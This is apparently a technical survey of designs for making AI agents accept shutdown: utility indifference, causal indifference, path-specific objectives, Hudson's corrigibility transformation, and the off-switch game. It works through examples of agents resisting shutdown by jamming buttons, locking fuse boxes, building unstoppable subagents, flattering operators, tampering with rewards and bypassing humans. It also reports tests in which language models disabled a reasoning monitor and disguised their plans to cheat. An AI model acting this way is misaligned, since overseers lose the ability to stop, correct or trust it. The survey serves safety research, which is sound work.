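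Holtman relies on this kind of incentive to meet the requirement for obedient subagents. He expects advanced agents to be unsure which subgoals they will pursue later, and therefore to keep control over what they build. That may often be true, but it depends on the task, and the designers don't choose how much stopping the subagents is worth. He also suggests that society make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without them. The agent would then choose the obedient software because it would give the higher normal reward.

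Holtman's penalty also misses some subagents. A subagent that builds only petrol engines can keep running after a button press without lowering the shutdown reward, because that reward counts only finished cars. The agent may then score well for shutting down while a subagent it built is still working. Adding K to a diagram doesn't solve this unless K covers every subagent and RS measures whether they have all stopped. Holtman notes that a penalty for unstoppable subagents would need precise definitions of "stopped" and of which subagents the agent created.

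### Access to the switch as a separate value

Nayebi argues that a single reward can't do all this. His impossibility result concerns agents that see only part of their environment and maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. The environment has three special features:

- an action that shuts the agent down for good, with a reward of 0 from then on;
- an action that permanently replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
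- some states that humans consider catastrophic but for which the agent still gets a positive reward.

He concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata across all such environments. An agent that expects any positive reward from continuing won't shut itself down. It will tamper with its reward as soon as it can, because no honest course of action yields as much reward. And if a valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, it will pass through that state to reach it.

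The proof assumes that shutdown is always worth 0. This leaves out the compensating term used in utility indifference, so the proof doesn't apply directly to that method. Like the agents in the proof, Nayebi's own agent maximises a single number, in its case a weighted sum of five utilities. It differs from them because some of these utilities directly reward deference and a working switch.

Access to the switch ranks second of the five, below deference to the human and above truthfulness, low impact and the task. Nayebi scores it as

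U2 = −|P(switch works before the action) − P(switch works after it)|

with both probabilities taken from the agent's own beliefs. Like Holtman's penalty, this applies whether or not anyone requests shutdown, and there is no compensation to cancel it. Suppose the disobedient software is certain to make the switch useless, and the two programs score equally on deference, truthfulness and impact. With weights α2 for the switch and α5 for the task, the disobedient software is worth 10α5 − α2 and the obedient software 9α5. The agent chooses obedience because α2 is larger than α5.

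If the task utility always lies between −B and B, Nayebi's conditions on the weights imply that α2 is more than 2B times α5, so no gain in the task can make up for the complete loss of a working switch. Gradual decay is harder to rule out. If α2 is 50 times α5, a one-percentage-point fall in the chance that the switch works lowers the agent's utility by 0.5α5, and the agent will accept that for one extra unit of task utility, which adds α5.

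Because the formula takes an absolute value, an agent that raises the chance of a working switch from 0.5 to 1 gets the same score, −0.5, as one that lowers it from 1 to 0.5. This term would therefore discourage an agent from repairing a broken switch, even though a corrigible agent is supposed to make such repairs. If the term penalised only decreases, it would no longer discourage repairs, but the agent would still need a positive reason to make them.

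His proof for the one-round game doesn't show how well this second value works, because the proof doesn't rely on that value. The agent can act at once, which disables the switch, wait for the human, or turn itself off. Deference alone makes it wait, which leaves the switch intact. The game has no choice like the one between two programs for the heavy machinery.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, in which the agent can create subagents. The extended guarantee bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But with his ordering of the weights, the bound requires safety margins so large that the agent must value a reward one round later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. (The smallest margin is at most α4, the weight on low impact, but must exceed a quantity greater than 8α4γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.) Few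 agents that plan a construction project would discount the future so steeply. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards to extend the result to more patient agents.

He stipulates that each subagent inherits the same five utilities when the agent creates it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent would choose to build obedient subagents if it could build others. Checking subagents afterwards has limits too, since he proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. A check over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent that passes it may still ignore a stop command later.

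## Changing the objective so that it ignores influence on the signal

Holtman and Nayebi both add terms to the agent's reward to protect the shutdown channel. Causal indifference instead changes which effects of a decision count. It scores each policy as if someone outside the model had set the shutdown signal, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the signal. Causal indifference also scores what happens after a shutdown request, which utility indifference in effect leaves out.

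### Intervening instead of conditioning

Carey and Everitt write causal indifference as a single line. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[RN | do(H = 1)] + E[RS | do(H = 0)]

The first term sets the signal to "no request" and the second sets it to "request".

| Step | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Second decision | Find the best response to the real signal, given the first decision | Choose both decisions together |
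| Compensating term | Expected RN without a request, minus expected RS after one | None |
| Value of a first decision | Expected RN, given that no request comes | Expected RN with H set to 1, plus expected RS with H set to 0 |

The real probability of a request, which cancels out under utility indifference, never enters the calculation under causal indifference.

In the warehouse robot's diagram, setting the signal removes its arrows from the first decision, D1, and from the state of the delivery. The robot can still jam the real button, but the effect no longer reaches its reward. The imagined signal in Carey and Everitt's diagram, which is always 1 for utility indifference, can also be 0 for causal indifference. This keeps the path

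D1 → K → S → R

from the first decision through the shutdown channel to the reward, and there is no longer a compensating term to cancel it.

Carey and Everitt prove that if at least one obedient policy exists, a large enough penalty for failing to stop makes the agent obedient. Their guarantee for utility indifference needs a stronger condition, that every first decision the agent might choose leaves it able to obey. (Both guarantees also assume that the person will ask for shutdown when it is needed, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which neither design ensures this.)

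The guarantee for causal indifference, unlike the one for utility indifference, also covers requests that never arise in practice. Even if the supervisor never stops the robot on days with a good delivery, do(H = 0) produces requests on those days too, so a robot that ignored them would incur the penalty on half of all days.

### The arm and the machinery again

If the agent waiting for a coin toss only watches, its score under causal indifference is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the intervention holds the button up anyway, so the score is still 5, whereas under utility indifference the arm was worth 10. If building the arm reduces the agent's reward by even 0.1, the causal indifference score for building it falls to 4.9, so the agent just watches.

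A free arm leaves the agent with no preference either way. For the same reason, a causally indifferent robot won't go out of its way to press its shutdown button, but it will step on a button in its path if walking around it takes longer.

The robot also no longer gains by hiding deliveries from its supervisor, because with the signal set to 1, it expects to sort 6 parcels either way.

The result for the heavy machinery changes more.

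| Software | RN with H set to 1 | RS with H set to 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores shutdown | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| Obeys shutdown | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The agent writes the obedient software, and would do so for any penalty above 1. Under utility indifference, no penalty was large enough. The agent would also accept a loss of 0.1 to fix a loose wire in the shutdown channel, since 9.9 + 0 is far better than 10 − 100.

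The plain mixture of the two rewards also led to obedient software, but it gave the agent a reason to prevent shutdown requests. A causally indifferent agent has no such reason, because its objective sets the signal to each of its two values regardless of what the agent does.

The drawback is that the agent prepares for a shutdown request as if it had a 50% chance of happening. In this example, the agent would sacrifice up to 100 units of normal reward for obedient software, compared with 25 under the plain mixture, which uses the real probability of 0.2. Designers can weight the two terms differently, but a low weight on shutdown can lead the agent to choose disobedient software again. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the disobedient software scores 9.99 − 0.1 = 9.89 and the obedient software scores 8.991. The agent would then choose the obedient software only if the penalty exceeded 999.

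### A button with a hidden mechanism

Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference to the researcher Jessica Taylor, who described in 2016 how a random device could replace the intervention. She imagined connecting the agent's shutdown button to a three-sided die that the agent can't see.

| Result of the roll | Probability | Effect on the button | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε | A hidden mechanism stops it from going down | q × RN |
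| b | ε | A hidden mechanism presses it | (1 − q) × RS |
| Blank | 1 − 2ε | It works as usual | 0 |

Here ε is a very small probability and q is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent's expected reward is

ε × (q × E[RN | do(H = 1)] + (1 − q) × E[RS | do(H = 0)])

Since ε multiplies everything, it doesn't affect which policy is best. With q = 1/2, the agent ranks policies exactly as in Carey and Everitt's version. As q approaches 1, the design becomes a form of utility indifference.

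On nearly every day the roll is blank and the agent's reward is 0 whatever it does. It still behaves sensibly, because it can't tell which days those are. If it sees that the button is down, it can earn reward only if the roll was b, so it maximises the shutdown reward. If the button is up, it can earn reward only if the roll was a, so it does its task. Pushing or guarding the button is pointless, since the mechanism overrides any force on it whenever the roll is a or b. Before it sees the button, the agent prepares for both cases. Taylor expected it to gather resources and put off important decisions until then.

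### Bad bets and resistance

Taylor also described two faults in this design. Both arise because the button's position doesn't depend on what anyone wants in the cases that the objective counts. The agent's beliefs may be accurate, but it acts as if it believed the signal was unrelated to what people intend.

The first fault is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the supervisor tries to press the button on one day in five, and another agent offers the robot a bet. The robot gains 9 parcels if the supervisor tries and the button stays up, and loses 1 parcel otherwise. With the signal set to 1, the bet is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so the robot accepts. But on an ordinary day the button works, so the robot loses its parcel whether or not the supervisor tries to press it.

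The same fault can affect routine choices. In the earlier example, the supervisor stops the robot on 90% of days with a damaged delivery and 10% of days with a good one. Before the delivery arrives, the robot must choose a setting for its sorting machine. The standard setting sorts 10 parcels from a good delivery and 2 from a damaged one, while the gentle setting sorts 8 from a good delivery and 5 from a damaged one.

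| Setting | Average with H set to 1 | Average on days without a press |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |
| Gentle | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 |

A utility-indifferent robot chooses the standard setting because it takes the absence of a press as evidence that the delivery was good. Conditioning on the signal keeps this evidence, but it also rewards an agent for faking it with an arm. Intervening on the signal removes that motive but discards the evidence, so a causally indifferent robot chooses the gentle setting and sorts 1.5 fewer parcels on each day that it works.

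The second fault concerns people who find that the button doesn't work. Taylor's example is a group that tries the button, sees it fail and turns to bombs. In the warehouse, suppose the supervisor cuts the power at the fuse box if the button doesn't respond, so the robot sorts nothing. With the signal set to 1, the robot expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 parcels. Locking the fuse box takes the time needed to sort one parcel but raises the expected total to 9, so the robot locks it. Nobody notices while the button works, but if it fails, the supervisor has no other way to stop the robot. A more capable agent might manipulate people so that they never try to stop it. Designers could ask people not to resist when the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic.

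Both faults also affect any version of utility indifference that sets the signal to 1. A robot that conditions on no press avoids both faults as long as the button is reliable, because a reliable button stays up only if nobody tried to press it.

### Editing the world the agent plans in

Holtman (2021) reaches similar designs in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* by separating the learning world, which the agent acts in, from the planning world, a model that the designers deliberately make inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the learning world.

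To build a stop button, Holtman leaves its effect out of the planning world. Pressing the button changes nothing there, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent a press. A separate rule in the learning world makes the agent do nothing once someone has pressed the button. Because the agent plans as if the shutdown signal H were always 1, it has no reason to give its subagents a stop function. Holtman says the general problem of stopping subagents remains unsolved.

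Another of Holtman's designs lets people correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. In an ordinary planning world, an agent rewarded for paperclips would take over the terminal, because entering a new reward function that gives a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000 per step is worth more than making 10 paperclips. Holtman redraws the planning world so that the rewards for all future steps depend on the terminal's current setting, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. This agent behaves exactly like an earlier one of his that used a balancing term to produce indifference, but the diagram makes it easier to see why.

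Holtman also found Taylor's second fault in this kind of design. In simulations from his earlier work, the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. A stop button can cause a similar problem indirectly. An agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and the threats may work better if it first blocks their access to the button, even though the button does nothing in the planning world.

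Holtman's remedies include a limit on expected reward, above which the agent stops automatically. Designers could also give people in the planning world weapons that they lack in reality, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. But Holtman warns that arming them could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous, since people in its planning world already have a reason to attack it. Each edit to the planning world removes one incentive but can create another, because of how the simulated people react.

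### Keeping the evidence

A better objective would ignore the agent's influence on the signal but keep the link between the signal and what people want. Armstrong and O'Rourke provide part of the answer in their survey of indifference methods, which they group by three aims:

- **Event-dependent rewards** let an agent's reward depend on an event without giving it a reason to influence that event.
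- **Effective disbelief** makes the agent act as if an event could never happen.
- **Seamless transition** moves the agent from one reward to another without changing how it behaves beforehand.

The compensating term in utility indifference is a method for seamless transition, while causal indifference makes the reward depend on an event.

One example is a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. It should give wristbands only to adults, and people check 1% of its decisions and correct any mistakes. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everyone a wristband and earns an expected reward of 0.99 per person. Giving wristbands only to people who look like adults would earn about 0.50.

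One solution is to count drinks only if a human has checked the customer's age. The robot can't influence a customer's age or who gets checked. It usually can't tell whether a check has happened, so it has to treat every customer as if they might be among the 1% who are checked. The random checks serve the same purpose as Taylor's die. Another solution is to base the reward on whether a customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of checking everyone's age. The robot's actual decision can't change this.

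*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops the idea of a default into a general method. The designers identify a "delicate" variable, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then compute the agent's reward as if this variable had the value it would have had under a default action, while everything else follows from what the agent actually does. The resulting objective uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the test for a control incentive.

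In the first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on that path, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. For an agent with a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person as still on the path, so pushing achieves nothing and the agent takes the long way.

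The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43. The agent therefore responded to the person's position without deliberately changing it, and designers want an agent to treat a shutdown signal the same way.

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective. Causal indifference replaces the signal with one that is unrelated to anything else, whereas using a default action keeps more of the signal's causes. For example, the robot's reward could depend on the signal that would have come if it had left the button alone. This imagined signal still stops the robot on 90% of days with damaged deliveries, so the standard setting looks better than the gentle one, at 9.2 parcels per working day against 7.7. The robot also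 turns down the bet, because in the imagined case the button goes down whenever the supervisor presses it.

The method also gives good results in the other two examples. If the default is to watch the coin toss, and a person requests shutdown 20% of the time, watching the toss and building the arm are each worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. In the machinery example, the obedient software is worth 7.2 and the disobedient software is worth −12.

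The robot may still resist in one case, when the supervisor wants to stop it because it has started doing something reckless. The imagined signal still shows no request, since she would have had no complaint under the default. The robot therefore expects her to go to the fuse box, and it may gain by locking it. Requests caused by the agent's own behaviour are among the most important for a shutdown button to handle.

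Armstrong and O'Rourke raise the related objection that a default policy is unsuitable if people want to use the event to control the agent in the actual world, because the reward then depends on an instruction that nobody gave. Designers also have to know what the instruction would have been. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects over several time steps. They suggest simulating the default policy or, if that is impossible, assuming that the variable evolves as usual or stays fixed.

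### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman object that removing a control incentive may not change what an agent does when the agent learns to predict rewards from data. Designers may replace one variable with its original value, but another variable that still counts may carry much of the same information. A learned predictor can use the second variable as a substitute for the first, and the agent then behaves as if its objective were unchanged.

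This could happen with a shutdown signal. On every ordinary day in the training data, the robot stops after the supervisor's hand reaches the button. A predictor could attribute the low output to the button press or to the hand, and the data would fit both. If it relies on the hand, setting the signal to 1 doesn't change its prediction. The robot still predicts that it will sort fewer parcels when the supervisor reaches for the button, so it has an incentive to keep her away.

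More varied data would help, but the necessary cases may be rare and unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys a weapon in a game for its looks. If artists are the only players whose purchases don't depend on how effective they think a weapon is, the AI may base its treatment of every player on artists. Taylor's die has a similar weakness. If ε is one in a thousand, the agent sees on only one day in 500 what happens when the mechanism overrides the button. Armstrong and Gorman note that Armstrong's original indifference method is less vulnerable to this problem, because its random event lies in the future and is independent of everything the agent does now.

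The researchers who proposed the control incentive agreed that side effects are especially likely when the variable and the reward are statistically related. Armstrong answered that the danger was worse than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as a limit on when their method is safe. The delicate variable must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Their second experiment simulated a case where it isn't stable, in which systems recommend articles to users who grow more interested in whatever they see. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

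A shutdown signal may be stable in a warehouse where the robot rarely goes near the button or its supervisor. A chatbot's signal is less likely to be stable, because anything the chatbot writes can affect whether the person asks it to stop. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

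Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, leaves the signal alone and changes how the agent's response to it affects the reward. The method applies to "updates", which include both shutdown and changes to the agent's goal, provided they arrive through a designated channel. It has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse any update that arrives.
2. For each action, estimate the total future reward under the original goal if the agent refuses.
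3. Pay the agent this amount at once, whether it actually refuses or accepts, and make it care only about the immediate payment.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

In symbols, the new reward for taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts
Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

where Q is the estimate from the second step. The warehouse robot that earns 1 per parcel and nothing for shutting down shows how this works.

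| Decision | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Jam the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the button, accept | 8.1 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the robot can refuse to stop without penalty, so jamming the button would only waste a parcel. The transformation then removes the advantage of refusing, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. As a result, the robot leaves the button alone and stops if asked.

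Hudson's main theorem covers every goal that doesn't value which goal the agent has. For any such goal, the transformed version is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would be the same if updates through the designated channel never took effect. Until someone first requests an update, the agent also scores as well on the original goal as an agent that still had that goal. This second result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal performs better when updates don't take effect.

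Causal indifference fixes the signal, whereas Hudson in effect fixes the agent's response. In Hudson's approach, the signal keeps its real causes, so the robot turns down the bet that the supervisor will press the button without effect. The estimates are also easier to learn, because an agent can refuse some updates during training and observe the results, so no one has to infer what would have happened if an arrow in a diagram had been missing.

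But the robot can refuse without loss only if people accept the refusal. If the supervisor responds by cutting the power, the estimate is 8 when the fuse box is open and 9 when the robot locks it, so the robot locks it and Taylor's problem of resistance returns.

The basic transformation also fails the machinery test. The estimates assume that the agent refuses to shut down, so the disobedient software is worth 10 and the obedient software 9. Hudson's extension for subagents lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalizes it for creating any that aren't corrigible. The penalty must be larger than any possible gain from creating them and, like Holtman's penalty for a broken shutdown channel, applies whether or not a request comes. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such subagents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work.

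Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent must cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent has pressed a button that disables the tile. One tile is the designated channel, which the agent can choose to ignore. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. The results below are for the setting where both tiles were active.

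| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The transformed agent came close to the 90% maximum. When only the designated tile was active, the agent accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, and the other versions again stayed below 10%. Agents with no option to refuse mostly took extra steps to disable the tile, as the theory predicts.

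In the second grid world, agents picked fruit, and taking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted the update in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for updating did almost as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting the update in 96% of runs, but accepted it in only 74% when fruit was scarce.

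Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests without getting caught and explained how to disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1% of cases. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, while the rate of cheating stayed at about 90%, as intended.

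These results are weaker evidence for the transformation than the grid-world results. The prompt instructed the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the fall from 73% to 1% may have happened only because they followed that instruction. The fall in disguised reasoning is more informative because the prompt contained no direct instruction to reduce it, though Kimi-K2.5 produced nearly all of that reasoning. Hudson did not train any of the language models on the transformed reward.

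## Checking whether the human can still stop the agent

An agent that gains nothing by influencing the shutdown signal, and stops whenever someone asks, can still do harm if nobody asks when they should. Carey and Everitt give an example in which this happens under both utility indifference and causal indifference. To rule out such harm, we have to look at the human's behaviour as well as the agent's incentives.

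### Manipulation as a side effect

The agent in the example first decides whether to manipulate its operator, and later whether to carry on or stop. Suppose it is a chatbot, and the manipulation is flattery, which earns it a small extra reward, γ. Half of all operators want the chatbot to run and half want it to stop. Regardless of what they want, half are susceptible to flattery and always let the chatbot run once it flatters them.

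| Variable | Meaning | Function |
|---|---|---|
| L | Whether the operator wants the chatbot to run (1) or stop (0) | 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| E | Whether the operator is susceptible (1) or not (0) | 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| D1 | Whether the chatbot flatters the operator | The agent's policy |
| H | The operator's request | 1 if L = 1, or if D1 = 1 and E = 1; otherwise 0 |
| D2 | Whether the chatbot carries on (1) or stops (0) | The agent's policy |
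| S | The shutdown event | S = D2 |
| U | The operator's utility | U = S(4L − 3) |
| RN | The normal reward | γD1 + S |
| RS | The shutdown reward | −βS, where β is positive |

(Carey and Everitt's figure prints different functions for H, S and U. The ones given here fit their description of the example and the result they report.)

Under either design, the chatbot carries on if nobody asks it to stop, and stops if somebody does. The operator's utility then depends on the flattery:

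| Operator | Probability | Without flattery | With flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it to run | 0.5 | Runs, 1 | Runs, 1 |
| Wants it to stop, not susceptible | 0.25 | Stops, 0 | Stops, 0 |
| Wants it to stop, susceptible | 0.25 | Stops, 0 | Runs, −3 |
| Expected utility | | 0.5 | −0.25 |

A chatbot that flatters people leaves them with an expected utility of −1/4, so they would do better if it always shut down.

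With γ = 0.1, the utility-indifferent chatbot's expected normal reward without a request is 1.1 if it flatters the operator and 1 if it doesn't, so it flatters. Causal indifference gives the same totals, because after do(H = 0) the chatbot stops and its shutdown reward is 0 either way. The result would be the same for any positive γ, and for an operator who loses 3,000 instead of 3, because neither score includes the operator's utility.

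Yet the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on the signal. Under utility indifference, the compensating term is 1.1 − 0 = 1.1. If the chatbot flatters the operator but the signal stays as it would have been without the flattery, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × (0 + 1.1) = 1.1, the same as before. Under causal indifference, the real signal doesn't enter the score. The chatbot flatters people for the extra 0.1 and changes their requests only as a side effect.

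Carey introduces *impact incentives* to describe such effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the variable differs on average by more than some threshold from its value under a baseline policy. The analyst chooses the baseline, the threshold and the measure of difference. If the baseline policy is never to flatter anyone, flattery changes the signal in a quarter of cases, so the chatbot has an impact incentive on the signal for any threshold below 0.25.

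The arrows allow an impact incentive on a variable whenever the variable and a reward are both downstream of the decision. An impact incentive doesn't require a path from the variable to the reward, unlike an instrumental control incentive. If the decision can't affect the variable, the variable is the same under an optimal policy as under the baseline. If the decision can't affect any reward, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. For a chatbot doing a useful task, the arrows could rule out an impact incentive on the signal only if nothing the chatbot wrote could affect the operator's request.

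Designers could instead penalise the impact. If the chatbot loses λ whenever the signal differs from what it would have been without flattery, flattery lowers its reward by λ/4 on average, which outweighs the extra 0.1 if λ is above 0.4. But Carey points out that this penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent gains by keeping it close to the baseline. If the chatbot does something reckless and the operator asks it to shut down, the request itself counts as an impact, so the chatbot could reduce its penalty by talking the operator out of it.

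### Vigilance and caution

Instead of looking for every side effect that might matter, Carey and Everitt specify what has to be true of the human. A person is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever it is needed:

if E[U | what the human sees] < E[U_{S=0} | what the human sees], then H = 0

Here U_{S=0} is the utility the human would have if the agent were stopped. Both expectations use the agent's real policy, including what it will do later. A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and someone who always asks is vigilant no matter how little they know. With better information, a person can stay vigilant while making fewer requests.

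The flattered operator fails this test in a quarter of cases. A chatbot following the manipulate-invert policy, which manipulates people into reversing their requests and then does the opposite of what they ask, passes this test but fails on obedience. It passes because it stops whenever stopping is better for the person, so continuing is never worse than stopping and the person never needs to request a stop.

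A vigilant human with an obedient agent can still be harmed, because the agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose a warehouse robot rearranges the shelves so that nobody else can find anything. The robot does its job badly, so the supervisor's utility is −5 while it runs. If it stops, work in the warehouse stops too, and her utility is −20. She can therefore be vigilant and still not ask for shutdown. The robot would obey if she asked, but she is worse off than if she had never had it.

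Carey and Everitt close the loophole by requiring *caution*, which means that stopping the agent does no net harm:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Zero means neutral utility, and the analyst has to decide what counts as neutral. The robot that rearranged the shelves is not cautious, because stopping it would give the supervisor a utility of −20.

A policy that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *shutdown instructable*. If it is obedient only on distribution, meaning that it obeys every request that has some chance of occurring, it is *weakly* shutdown instructable. Whether a policy meets the standard depends on the person as well as the agent, so the same chatbot can meet it with an operator who ignores flattery but not with one who is swayed by it.

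### Why the three conditions protect the human

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6 states that a shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any situation in which, given what the human sees, stopping the agent would be better than letting it carry on. A vigilant human requests shutdown, and an obedient agent stops. The human therefore gets the same utility as if the agent had been stopped from outside.
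2. In every other situation, letting the agent carry on is at least as good as stopping it, by definition.
3. What the human sees comes before the shutdown event, so forcing a shutdown would not change how likely each situation is. Averaging over all situations therefore gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
4. Caution makes E[U_{S=0}] at least 0, so E[U] is at least 0 too.

The first step uses only requests that really occur, so weak shutdown instructability is enough. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's goals or how it reaches its decisions. It requires the human to ask for shutdown when it is needed, but not to be rational in general.

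The guarantee is modest, since an agent that does nothing also gives the human a utility of 0. It also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue because they gain on balance. Shutdown instructability is easier to test than the 2015 definition of corrigibility because it concerns only behaviour and its consequences. The 2015 definition also rules out attempts at manipulation, so it partly concerns the agent's intentions.

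Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. For withheld information, this holds only on average. Suppose an agent knows whether its plan is good (worth 4 to the supervisor) or bad (worth −2), and the two are equally likely. If the agent doesn't tell her which it is, the plan is worth 1 on average, so a vigilant supervisor can let it go ahead. If the agent told her, she would stop the bad plans, raising the average to 2. By saying nothing, the agent avoids shutdown in the half of cases where the plan is bad, without breaking any of the three conditions.

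### What each indifferent design needs

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which the utility indifference design (Proposition 16) and the causal indifference design (Proposition 17) are shutdown instructable. Both propositions assume a large enough penalty for failing to stop.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first decision the agent might choose leaves the human vigilant | Every optimal policy leaves the human vigilant |
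| Ability to obey | Every first decision the agent might choose leaves it able to obey | At least one policy is obedient |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious |
| Chance of each instruction | Above zero under every policy | No condition |
| Result | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

The condition on the ability to obey explains why the results with the heavy machinery differ. The agent could write obedient software there, but under utility indifference it had no reason to.

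The vigilance condition is essentially the same for both designs, and the chatbot example isolates it. The chatbot can always obey, both instructions have some chance of occurring, and stopping the chatbot always gives the operator a utility of 0. The designs fail in this example only because the operator is not vigilant.

Carey and Everitt call this condition a bridging assumption. It connects the agent's indifference to the signal with the human's asking for shutdown when they need to. Neither design ensures that the assumption holds. An indifferent agent leaves its operator vigilant if its task never rewards anything that misleads or distracts them. A designer would have to check this for each task. Indifference also gives the agent no reason to correct a misunderstanding it didn't cause. If a supervisor wrongly believes that a conveyor belt is safe, a robot that is indifferent to her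 instruction gains nothing by correcting her.

### Guessing what the human wants

Shutdown instructability also requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. An agent might instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if the agent always stops, without having to be asked, when stopping would be better given what the human sees. A policy that is shutdown aligned and cautious also gives the human at least 0 utility, because the first step of the earlier proof now holds by definition.

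Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but not the other way round, as the manipulate-invert policy shows. Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned policy is at least weakly shutdown instructable:

- the agent doesn't always shut down;
- it stops if and only if it decides to;
- whenever the human requests shutdown or isn't vigilant, the agent can't rule out that stopping would be better;
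- the agent is cautious.

The third condition is the most important because an agent that is never sure what people want has to rely on their instructions to know when to stop.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a way to build such an agent. The agent maximises the human's utility without knowing what it is, and treats the human's behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to shutdown. In the game, a robot with a plan can bypass the human and carry it out at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, the human can allow the plan or switch the robot off.

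Suppose the robot believes the plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational human would allow only a good plan, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot waits. *The Off-Switch Game* proves (Theorem 1) that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

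Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the indifference results of Soares and colleagues. Suppose the robot treats the human as part of the environment and expects a 20% chance of being switched off, regardless of the plan's value. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 it gets by acting at once. The robot values the off switch only if it takes a press as evidence that the plan is bad.

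The robot's incentive to wait therefore depends on how reliable it thinks the human is. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. The robot bypasses a human who errs more than 40% of the time. If it is 90% sure that the plan is good, it bypasses anyone who errs more than 10% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But an overconfident robot will also bypass an adult who is right.

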